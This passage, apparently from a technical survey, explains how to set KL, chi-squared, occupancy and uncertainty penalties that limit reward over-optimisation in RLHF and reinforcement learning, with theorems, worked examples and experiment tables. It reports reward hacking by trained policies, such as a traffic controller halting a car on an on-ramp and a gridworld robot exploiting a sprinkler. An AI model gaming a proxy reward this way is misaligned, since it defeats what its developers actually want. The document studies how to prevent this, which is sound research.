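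s = V × exp(2R) × √(log(N/delta)/n)

Their main theorem holds with probability at least 1 − delta, for every target at once, and up to a constant factor:

shortfall ≤ s × √C\* + beta × C\* + s²/beta

This has the same three terms as before, with s in place of epsilon. The theorem assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the class of generators contains the best one for the true reward under the method's penalty.

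A penalty that was right for a small pilot dataset is too strong for a large one, because s falls as 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error, the best beta and the bound. If 10,000 comparisons give an epsilon of 0.1, then 40,000 should give about 0.05, and beta in the example above drops from 0.017 to 0.008.

The theorem is much less useful for computing beta from scratch. The factor exp(2R) rises from 7.4 when R is 1 to 22,026 when R is 5. The logarithm is a bigger problem because it grows with the number of parameters. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a generator with about a billion parameters on 92,900 comparisons. If each parameter takes 16 bits, log N is about 11 billion, and the square root in s is about 345 before it is multiplied by the other factors. This count is crude, and finer complexity measures exist for infinite classes, but the theorem doesn't give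 a realistic value for a neural network. A developer who wants a number has to measure epsilon at one dataset size and use the theorem only to extrapolate to other sizes.

Choosing beta well also requires knowing C\*. Without it, Huang, Zhan and colleagues set beta proportional to s, and the guarantee then grows with C\* instead of √C\*. They prove that when the generators come from a class of bounded reward models, a single beta achieves √C\* for all targets. But they note in a footnote that it is unclear how to choose this beta from data, because it depends on the candidate generators' coverage and true reward, and the true reward is unknown.

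If there is a separate reward model with a known epsilon, a developer can set the penalty without knowing C\*. The generator that maximises the guaranteed minimum, with epsilon × √C as the penalty, falls short of any target by at most 2 × epsilon × √C\*. The same generator also maximises the proxy reward minus beta × C when beta equals epsilon/(2 × √C), where the C in beta is the generator's own coverage, which the developer can estimate from samples. The developer still has to find epsilon, which cannot be read directly from preference labels.

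The Bradley-Terry assumption also matters. If preferences can be circular, so that people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the natural aim is a generator that no other generator beats on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct two such problems in which the reference model covers that generator well, with density ratios of at most 2. Every method falls short of this aim by a fixed amount on at least one of the two problems, however many comparisons it has.

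### Changing the link function

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the penalty without training a separate reward model. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Solving p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)/Z for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × log w(y) + a constant for each prompt

Every generator therefore implies a reward function. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO can train the generator directly on the comparisons by maximising the probability of the labellers' choices under its implied rewards.

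The link function turns a density ratio w into a reward. The new method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes this function from log w to w + log w. Its only other change is to clip the difference between two implied rewards to at most 2R. The w term comes from an added chi-squared penalty, and the log w term comes from the KL penalty, which the method keeps. If the chi-squared divergence is defined without the factor of one half, the whole penalty is beta/2 × chi-squared + beta × KL.

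The penalty includes a KL term because a KL term of any positive weight keeps every output's probability above zero. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal density ratio is (r(y) − Z)/(2 × beta) wherever that is positive and zero elsewhere, where Z is now the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-output example with proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2, maximising the proxy reward minus 0.2 × C gives probabilities of 0, 0.083 and 0.917. The first output's reward can't be recovered from its density ratio, because any lower reward would also have given a probability of zero. The guarantee is the same for every KL weight up to the one the method uses.

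A generator trained with the new link function exactly maximises the penalised objective for its own implied reward, so the three-term argument still applies even though there is no separate reward model.

The new link function reduces how far a high reward can move the generator. Suppose beta is 0.05 and one output's estimated reward is 1 higher than that of another output whose density ratio is 1. The link function must then rise by 20 between the two. With log w, the better output gets a density ratio of exp(20), about 485 million. With w + log w, it gets about 18. In general, the KL optimum allows density ratios up to about exp(R/beta), whereas the mixed penalty limits them to about 1 + R/beta, apart from constant factors. Both penalties allow ratios down to about exp(−R/beta).

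The linear limit matters most for outputs that the reference model almost never produces. If the reference model produces an output once in 10,000 samples and R/beta is 20, the mixed penalty caps that output's probability at about 0.2%, however highly the reward model rates it, while the KL limit does not restrict it.

For developers who do train a reward model, the same paper analyses a version that fits the reward model first and then runs an algorithm such as PPO. The penalty on each output is beta × w/(1 + c × w), where c is a small smoothing constant. Without smoothing, a single sampled output with a huge density ratio could dominate the estimated penalty. With c at the largest value the theorem allows, beta/(8R), the penalty on one output never exceeds 8R. The guarantee no longer depends on V. It keeps the three terms and adds one for the limited number of prompts and one for incomplete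 optimisation. Developers can shrink the prompt term by adding prompts, which need no labels.

### Why a better KL coefficient may not exist

Huang, Zhan and colleagues use the four-output example to test whether a KL penalty with a larger beta would do just as well. They consider the case where the sample contains neither rare output and the fitted reward model wrongly gives C the reward of 1 that belongs to B. No method could learn to return B from such data. A reasonable target is to always return A, which makes up half of the reference model's outputs and has a true reward of 0.5. This policy has a C\* of only 2.

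With n = 100 and beta = 0.05, the KL optimum for this reward model returns the worthless output C 99.5% of the time. The optimum of the proxy reward minus 0.05 × C returns output C 3.5% of the time and A the other 96.5%. The KL optimum also lowers the probability of A, the best output in the data, from 50% to 0.5%. This is a known problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of responses that labellers preferred.

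The KL penalty does work in this case if beta is larger. At beta = 0.22, its optimum returns A 83% of the time and falls only 0.08 short of the target. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a second, equally likely prompt. On this prompt, A is worth a small amount, everything else is worth 0, and the reward model is correct. Returning A reliably on the second prompt requires a small beta, but a small beta leads the generator to return C on the first.

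They prove that, for any beta, the KL-based method's shortfall can shrink slowly or not at all as the number of comparisons, n, grows. If ties between equally good reward functions are resolved in the worst way, then with probability at least 6% the shortfall is at least a fixed constant when beta is below 1/(2 log n), and at least proportional to 1/log n when beta is above it. The chi-squared method with beta proportional to 1/√n has a shortfall of order 1/√n. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, whereas halving 1/√n requires four times as many.

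Solving the two-prompt problem for each penalty, with the wrong reward model and the best possible beta, gives these shortfalls:

| n | KL penalty | chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.000005 |

At n = 100 the two shortfalls differ by a factor of three, and neither is large. The example proves that the KL penalty can be the wrong shape, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues designed it to prove this, and real reward models may err in ways that suit the KL penalty better.

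### The summarisation experiment

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the task Stiennon and colleagues used. The reference model was Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. For 512 prompts, GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained models won, with the standard error over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

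| beta | epochs | chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At beta = 0.005, DPO's performance collapses while the new method's barely drops. But the same beta gives a weaker penalty in DPO, and at equal beta DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was indeed much larger. With each method at its best setting in the table, the scores are 56.5 and 55.8, a difference well within the noise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the new method is less sensitive to a badly chosen beta, but it gives little reason to expect that a developer who has already tuned beta for DPO would get better summaries by switching.

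The experiment is also a loose test of the theory. Density ratios made training unstable, so Huang, Zhan and colleagues used a more general link function with two extra parameters, which DPO lacked and which they chose by a small grid search. Their list of settings suggests that only the runs with beta = 0.05 and two epochs used the chi-squared form. The other runs replaced w with its fourth root, which corresponds to a divergence between KL and chi-squared. The density ratio can then grow roughly as the fourth power of R/beta, which is still far slower than exponential growth. Huang, Zhan and colleagues state, without writing out the proof, that similar guarantees hold for these weaker divergences but improve more slowly as n grows.

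They also did not set beta from epsilon or n. The two beta values in the table are a standard choice for DPO and one tenth of that value.

### Scoring a generator by the worst reward that fits

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the same concern but do not use a coverage penalty. They evaluate each candidate generator under an adversarial reward function, chosen to minimize the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons and a weight eta times the generator's mean reward. This mean reward is measured relative to a baseline generator, after subtracting a KL penalty. The method returns the generator for which the minimum sum is highest.

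The four-output example illustrates this with both eta's reward term and a small KL coefficient. A generator that always returns C earns a high reward under one reward function, but the other function fits the sample equally well and assigns C zero reward, so the generator's score is near zero. A generator that always returns A earns 0.5 under both functions, so the method ranks it higher.

The theorem sets both weights from the number of comparisons, n. It takes beta = 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons, and makes eta proportional to 1/√n, with a factor that depends on the reward range and the complexity of the reward class. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient that differs from √C\*. This coefficient compares the largest error a reward function in the class can make on the target's outputs with its error on the training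 comparisons. If the class contains only simple functions, the coefficient can be small even where density ratios are large.

Finding the worst reward function for every generator is impractical for language models, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order and look for one reward function that minimises the objective when the generator responds to it optimally. The problem then reduces to a simple training loss, the DPO loss plus eta × beta times a term that raises the probability of the responses labellers preferred.

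Liu and colleagues state that reversing the order is valid only if the reward class is convex or nearly so. Huang, Zhan and colleagues object that this condition is unrealistic for language models, and the simplified method also fails on their two-prompt problem for every beta and every weight on the extra term. The reward class in that problem contains only two functions. When the sample includes neither B nor C, both functions give the same value of the objective, so the method may pick the wrong one. A convex class would also contain their average, which values B and C at 0.5 each. A generator can gain less by exploiting the average, so the minimisation would select it, and the resulting generator would gain nothing by choosing C over A. The objection does not apply to the original, impractical version.

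In experiments with two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the simplified method's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Each comparison used 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.15% to 23.28% for the first model and from 15.36% to 15.51% for the second. Liu and colleagues chose eta = 0.005 by comparing results on a held-out split and kept the same beta as in the DPO runs, rather than taking the weights from their theorem.

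### When the penalised value is itself the goal

So far the aim has been a high true reward, with the penalty as a means to it. But the KL penalty also serves to keep outputs coherent and varied, which a developer may value for its own sake. The developer then aims for a high value of the true reward minus beta × KL, with beta chosen in advance. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that achieving this aim takes far less data when the required precision is high.

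A generator trained on the learned reward maximises the penalised proxy. The KL term makes the true penalised value curve around its maximum, so a small deviation from the optimum lowers it very little. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss in penalised value is at most 1/beta times the average squared reward error under a generator that lies between the learned optimum and the true one. In the three-output example at beta = 1, overrating the high output by 1.5 lowers the penalised value by 0.27. Overrating it by 0.15 would lower the value by 0.0025, about a hundred times less for a tenfold smaller error.

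The loss falls as 1/n because the squared error does. To reduce the loss to g, a developer needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(beta × g) instead of 1/g². With beta = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the developer needs a tenth as many labels, other factors being equal. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of labels, proportional to the smaller of the two expressions. The faster rate therefore appears only when g is below beta.

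Their method needs two rounds of labelling. In the first, people rate outputs of the reference model, and the developer fits a reward model and derives an intermediate generator from it. In the second, people rate that generator's outputs, and the developer refits the reward model on all the data before producing the final generator. The method works for both numerical ratings and pairwise preferences, but pairwise preferences again introduce a factor that is exponential in the reward range.

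The first round must be large enough to make the reward model accurate to within about beta on every output. Its size is proportional to D²/beta², where D² is the largest possible ratio of two reward functions' squared disagreement on a single output to their average squared disagreement on reference outputs. In the four-output example, the two functions differ by 1 on B and C, and their mean squared difference is 0.01, so D² is 100. With beta = 0.1, the first round would need some constant times 10,000 labels before the faster rate applied.

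This result doesn't help in choosing beta, because beta is part of the goal. A developer who cares only about the true reward could shrink beta in proportion to g so that the penalty no longer distorts the answer, but the number of labels would then again be proportional to 1/g², which removes the result's advantage.

### Starting from a measured error

A sample-size guarantee has to cover every reward model that training might have produced, which introduces huge complexity terms. Huang, Block and colleagues instead take one reward model as given and express their guarantees in terms of its epsilon, so it no longer matters how the developer trained the model or how many labels they used. If held-out numerical ratings give an epsilon of 0.1, the developer can use that number directly in the formula for beta.

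Their lower bound on the shortfall is a quarter of epsilon × √C\* for coverage of 16 or more. The penalty tuned by the formula above has a shortfall of at most 2 × epsilon × √C\*, so without more information about the error, no other method can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of eight.

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty without any training. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws candidate outputs from the reference model and accepts or rejects them so that the accepted output approximately follows the optimal distribution under the penalised objective. Basic rejection sampling accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and the average number of draws it needs is the largest possible density ratio. Under the penalty beta × C, this is at most 1 + R/(2 × beta). With R = 1 and the worked example's beta of 1/60, the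 limit is 31 draws. For the KL optimum at the same beta, the limit is exp(60), or about 10²⁶.

Best-of-n sampling has no beta, so the number of samples, n, has to be tuned instead. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that a well-chosen n gives optimal results only if the target's density ratio is bounded on every output, not just on average. Beyond a critical n, more samples make the result worse. With their own method, additional samples only bring the result closer to the penalised optimum.

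They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a reward model called OASST to choose among answers. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the learned reward of the chosen answers kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy did not fall, and the learned reward levelled off at a value that depended on beta. The developer still has to choose beta, but trying another value requires only another round of sampling, not retraining.

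## Setting the penalty from the correlation between learned and true reward

Unlike epsilon, a correlation coefficient does not depend on the scale of the scores. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a penalty from the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference model's outputs. Their theory also covers handwritten proxy rewards and systems that act over many steps, such as an insulin controller.

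Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, measured over the reference model's outputs, is r, where r is greater than zero. The proxy may be wrong by any amount on outputs that the reference model never produces. They chose this definition over a limit on the worst-case error because realistic proxies can be arbitrarily far from the true reward in some situations.

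In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a generator optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference model. This is a stricter test than over-optimisation. In the three-output example where the high output has a true reward of 0.5, lowering beta from 1 to 0.2 reduces the mean true reward from 0.577 to 0.503. This is over-optimisation but not reward hacking, because the mean is still above the reference model's 0.500.

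### The theorem and its coefficient

Measure each reward in standard deviations from its mean on the reference model's outputs. Write a for the proxy reward in these units and b for the true reward. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, and the average of a × b is r. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is a − r × b. Its mean is 0 and its variance is

1 + r² − 2 × r × r = 1 − r²

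The Cauchy-Schwarz step that produced the chi-squared bound now applies to this unexplained part instead of the raw error:

E_p[a] − r × E_p[b] ≤ √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared

E_p[a] is the proxy gain over the reference model and E_p[b] is the true gain, each in standard deviations. Rearranging gives the theorem:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared) / r

It holds for every generator that produces only outputs the reference model can also produce. To maximise the right-hand side, a developer can multiply it by r and by the proxy's standard deviation, which leaves the proxy reward minus lambda × √chi-squared, with

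lambda = (standard deviation of the proxy reward) × √(1 − r²)

| r | √(1 − r²) | largest possible guarantee at chi-squared = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.74 |

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no generator can gain more than √chi-squared standard deviations of proxy reward. The last column follows from this cap, which limits the guarantee to at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √chi-squared. Without the cap, dividing by r would seem to make a poorly correlated proxy more useful.

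Lambda is sensitive to small errors in r when r is close to 1. A developer who estimates r as 0.99 when it is really 0.95 will use less than half the penalty the theorem requires.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and fine-tuning has raised the proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, this lower bound is (1.5 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = −0.375, so the generator may be worse than the reference model. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of 6.25.

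### How the correlation relates to epsilon

Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reward model's mean squared error is a fraction f of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − f. An epsilon of 0.3 standard deviations of true reward gives f = 0.09, so r is at least 0.91. This bound can be tightened. The best straight-line prediction of the true reward from the model's scores leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, and the model's own squared error can't be smaller than that. So 1 − r² is at most 0.09, which means r is at least √0.91 ≈ 0.954 and √(1 − r²) is at most 0.3.

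In the three-output example with the high output worth 0.5, r is 0.5 and the proxy's standard deviation is 0.816, so lambda is 0.707. This equals the epsilon found earlier after removing the mean error, and the theorem guarantees the same true gain of 0.059 at beta = 1. The two coefficients usually differ, but they agree here because the best straight-line fit of the proxy to the true reward has a slope of 1.

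Any positive slope gives a valid bound. The epsilon bound uses a slope of 1, and the theorem uses the slope of the best fit. Choosing the slope that makes the guarantee largest gives

true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − G²)

where G is the proxy gain in standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reach this formula by another route. They assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to the proxy, and they work out which one would be worst for a given generator. Some reward function attains their bound, so r alone cannot support a better one.

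In the example with r = 0.8, the sharper bound gives a guarantee of 0.41 at a divergence of 4, compared with 0.375 from the original theorem. At a divergence of 9, the guarantees are −0.36 and −0.375. Both reach zero at a divergence of 6.25, and in general the two bounds certify the same generators as better than the reference model. The difference is larger for weak correlations. With r = 0.3, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 4, the original theorem allows a loss of 3.0 standard deviations, while the sharper bound allows 1.4.

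Both bounds can be improved easily for language models. In one example, the model receives one of two prompts. The first, which it receives two thirds of the time, has a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth −1, and the reference model gives each half the time. The second has only one possible answer, worth 0. The reward model scores the good answer 1, the bad answer 0 and the only answer to the second prompt −1, so r is 0.5. Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.60. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that the theorem can fail to guarantee any improvement even when a generator could improve both rewards.

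Most of the problem in this example comes from the prompt with only one answer, because no generator can change that answer's score. If the developer subtracts each prompt's mean from both rewards before computing the correlation, the reward model's scores become 0.5, −0.5 and 0, while the true rewards stay at 1, −1 and 0. The correlation is now 1, and the guarantee equals the actual gain. The subtraction is valid because fine-tuning changes the answers but not the prompts. It also removes the arbitrary constant that training on preference data leaves in each prompt's scores. The developer still needs ratings of true quality to compute r, which holds only for the reference model's outputs.

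### Occupancy measures

When a system acts over many steps, its early actions affect which situations arise later. A policy is the model that chooses the actions. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with a step t moves ahead weighted by gamma^t for a discount factor gamma below 1. A policy's total reward, suitably scaled, is the average reward over this distribution, so the theorem also holds when p is the occupancy measure of the new policy and q is that of the reference policy.

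Developers usually penalise the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in each situation, which is easier to compute. Small differences can add up. In the glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step because the proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and this led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee. This covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence of the same family, scaled by any increasing function chosen in advance. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy earns more penalised proxy reward than the reference policy but less true reward.

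In an example of the construction with r = 0.8 and gamma = 0.99, about 10% of episodes start in a good state. The reference policy leaves this state with probability 1% at each step and never returns. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state that follows, and the proxy reward has the opposite signs. In nearly all other episodes, the two rewards agree and the policy's choices have no effect.

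A policy that leaves the good state with probability 2% per step gains 0.033 in proxy reward and loses 0.033 in true reward. Its average chi-squared divergence in action probabilities is only 0.0003. Even with the theorem's coefficient of 0.6 on the square root, the penalty is 0.011, which is less than the proxy gain, so the change looks worthwhile. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.011, which gives a penalty of 0.064, more than the proxy gain. As gamma approaches 1 and the probability of leaving falls correspondingly, the action penalty shrinks towards zero while the loss of true reward stays about the same.

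The theorem applies to penalties fixed before the environment is known. A developer may still be able to tune an action penalty to work for a particular task.

For single-turn text, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and there is no later step. The probability of the prompt is the same for both models, so it cancels from the density ratio, and the divergence between occupancy measures equals the output divergence averaged over prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for KL when each token counts as a separate action. It holds because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two penalties to differ once developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, where the user or the tool also affects what comes next.

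### Estimating the divergence

A language model computes the probability of its own response, but there is usually no way to compute how often a policy will reach a particular traffic jam or glucose level. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate the density ratio w with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from those of the reference policy. With the usual logistic loss, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = log w. The average of exp(d) − 1 over the new policy's experience then estimates the chi-squared divergence.

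Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, repeats four steps. It collects experience from both policies, trains the discriminator, replaces each reward and runs PPO on the result. The replacement reward is, apart from a constant,

proxy reward − (lambda / √chi-squared) × exp(d)

The weight on the density ratio thus adjusts automatically as the policy changes. Because exp(d) can become very large, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the discriminator's contribution to each reward and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. These measures keep training stable but weaken the penalty on rare situations, where it would be largest under the theory.

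Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original discriminator received too few training updates per round to estimate the ratio well, and that the resulting policies still visited situations the reference policy never reached. More updates reduced these visits. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier found the discriminator accurate in the glucose simulator. The error bound Liu, Sun and Zheng prove shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

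### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in 2024 on four control tasks and one language-model task:

- In the traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true reward penalised commuting time. Without a penalty, the controlled car stopped on the on-ramp for good so that traffic on the highway could flow freely.
- In the pandemic simulator, where the policy set the level of lockdown, the proxy left out political cost.
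- In the glucose simulator, the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato appeared to be watered.
- In the language-model task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was the generator, a 70-million-parameter reward model was the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the true reward.

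Only the language-model task used a learned reward. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five random seeds, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| | traffic | pandemic | glucose | gridworld | language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
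| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 | as for actions |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | as for actions |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Each penalised entry comes from the best coefficient in a sweep, and Laidlaw and colleagues identified the best one by its true reward. A developer could not do this, as Liu, Sun and Zheng point out. The table therefore shows what each penalty can achieve when someone tunes it with information that training normally lacks. (For KL occupancy in the gridworld, the full sweep contains 7.32, while the main results list 6.86.)

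The advantage of occupancy penalties is clearest for glucose, where action penalties did no better than the reference policy and occupancy penalties achieved most of the possible gain. The choice between chi-squared and KL matters less. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties based only on situations, not actions. With these, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic simulator (−1.34 against −2.18) and the pandemic simulator (−10.24 against −10.68), though KL's traffic results varied greatly between seeds.

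On the language-model task, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the reference model's, the chi-squared models won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The median for the KL models was 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%.

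Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It beat the reference model at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

This comparison may not apply to the usual KL penalty, which developers subtract from the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead added log w + 1/w − 1 to the training loss for each sampled response. The average of this expression is the KL divergence, but if the software differentiates it with the sampled responses held fixed, the average gradient is that of KL(q‖p), the divergence with the two models swapped. That divergence mainly penalizes a generator for dropping the reference model's outputs and does much less to stop it from producing outputs that are rare under the reference model.

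### Was the formula's coefficient the best one?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested coefficients for the chi-squared occupancy penalty from 0.01 to 1 times the proxy reward's standard deviation. Each multiple can be compared directly with √(1 − r²), which allows a partial check.

| lambda / standard deviation | traffic | pandemic | glucose | gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
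| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

The best multiple was 0.2 in three environments and 0.02 in the pandemic simulator. The formula gives 0.2 only if r is 0.98, and 0.02 only if r is 0.9998. A correlation of 0.9998 is hard to believe for the pandemic proxy, which leaves out political cost. So the best coefficient was probably well below the formula's value in the pandemic simulator, and probably below it in the other three environments too, unless their proxies correlated very closely with the true reward.

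Some gap is to be expected, because the formula, like the epsilon bound, protects against the worst case.

In the traffic simulator, too small a coefficient did far more damage than too large a one, and cutting the multiple from 0.2 to 0.05 turned an improvement into a severe decline. At 0.1, the standard deviation of about 30 shows that the penalty failed for some seeds, even though the median looks safe. A multiple of 0.2 gave a median above the reference policy's in all four environments. Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer without a reliable estimate of r has some reason to start at or above 0.2 and reduce the penalty cautiously.

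The glucose result at a multiple of 1 is harder to explain. Since √(1 − r²) cannot exceed 1, this penalty is at least as strong as the theorem requires. The reference policy has a penalised gain of zero, so the policy that maximises the objective has a gain of at least zero, and by the theorem it cannot lose true reward. Yet the median fell from −72.6 to −113.3. The guarantee applies only to the exact optimum, so training must have stopped short of it, or the clipped and estimated penalty must have differed too much from the real one.

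The language-model runs cannot test the formula because they penalized the chi-squared divergence itself, not its square root. The best coefficient of 0.0008 is therefore not an estimate of lambda.

### What later work found

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies on their sharper bound in the same five environments, again with five seeds. Their method did best on worst-case reward, as expected since it maximises that quantity, and remained competitive on true reward. When they gave the original algorithm the same longer discriminator training, its worst-case results also improved. Part of the original method's weakness was therefore poor estimation of the divergence, which no choice of lambda corrects.

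They chose r by trying several values in each environment and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, rather than by measuring it. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the gridworld and the language model. This method avoids using the true reward, but it makes r a tuning parameter again. In the original formula, the values for the four control tasks would give multiples between 0.44 and 0.95, all above the best ones in the sweeps. Liu, Sun and Zheng write that no principled method for choosing r exists yet.

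In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) object to tying a policy to a reference at all, because a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also block real improvement. If a hacking policy earns more proxy reward than a good policy and also lies closer to the reference, the hacking policy scores higher at every lambda. The formula's lambda would still prevent a loss in that case, but only by keeping the policy at or near the reference.

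The alternative from Opryshko and colleagues checks each new piece of experience before the policy learns from it. The algorithm trains one copy of the policy with that experience and one without it, scores both using its current learned estimate of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It doesn't require a trusted reference policy, but it does require initial data free of hacking, and its guarantee assumes that the learned estimate is accurate for both copies. For the gridworlds, they obtained those data by removing the opportunity to hack from the environment, which requires knowing the hack in advance.

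## Penalising each output by the uncertainty of its reward

With a single fixed coefficient beta, the penalty for tripling an output's probability is the same whether the laboratory has measured that output many times or has never measured anything like it. If the developer can estimate how wrong the reward model might be on each output, they can penalise mainly the uncertain ones. The simplest way is to subtract an error bar g(y) from the reward of each output y.

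### The objective and its guarantee

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, use this approach for design problems in which researchers have a fixed set of past measurements and cannot make new ones during training. Their method, BRAID, fine-tunes a diffusion model, which generates an output by removing noise in many small steps. They assume that, with high probability,

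|r(y) − true reward of y| ≤ g(y) for every valid output y

where r is the learned reward and a valid output is one that the reference model can produce. Training then uses the penalised reward and keeps the KL term:

maximise: average of (r(y) − g(y)) over the generator's outputs − beta × KL(p‖q)

The optimum has the familiar form, q(y) × exp((r(y) − g(y))/beta)/Z.

In the three-output example, the high output has a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of only 0.5. If the error bars are 0.2 for the low and middle outputs and 1.6 for the high one, subtracting them from the proxy rewards gives penalised rewards of −0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. At beta = 0.2, the generator then returns the middle output 88% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.935, compared with 0.503 for the KL penalty alone at the same beta.

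Only the differences between error bars matter. Subtracting 1.6 from all three rewards would not change the optimum, because the constant cancels. The assumption therefore only has to hold after the developer subtracts the best constant for each prompt.

Proving the guarantee takes three steps. A generator's penalised value is its mean true reward minus beta × KL, and its pessimistic value is the same quantity with r − g in place of the true reward.

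1. Since r − g never exceeds the true reward, the trained generator's penalised value is at least its pessimistic value.
2. Training maximises the pessimistic value, so the trained generator's is at least as high as that of any target.
3. The target's pessimistic value is lower than its penalised value by the average of (true reward − r + g), which is at most twice the average of g.

Together these give

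penalised value of target − penalised value of trained generator ≤ 2 × average of g over the target's outputs

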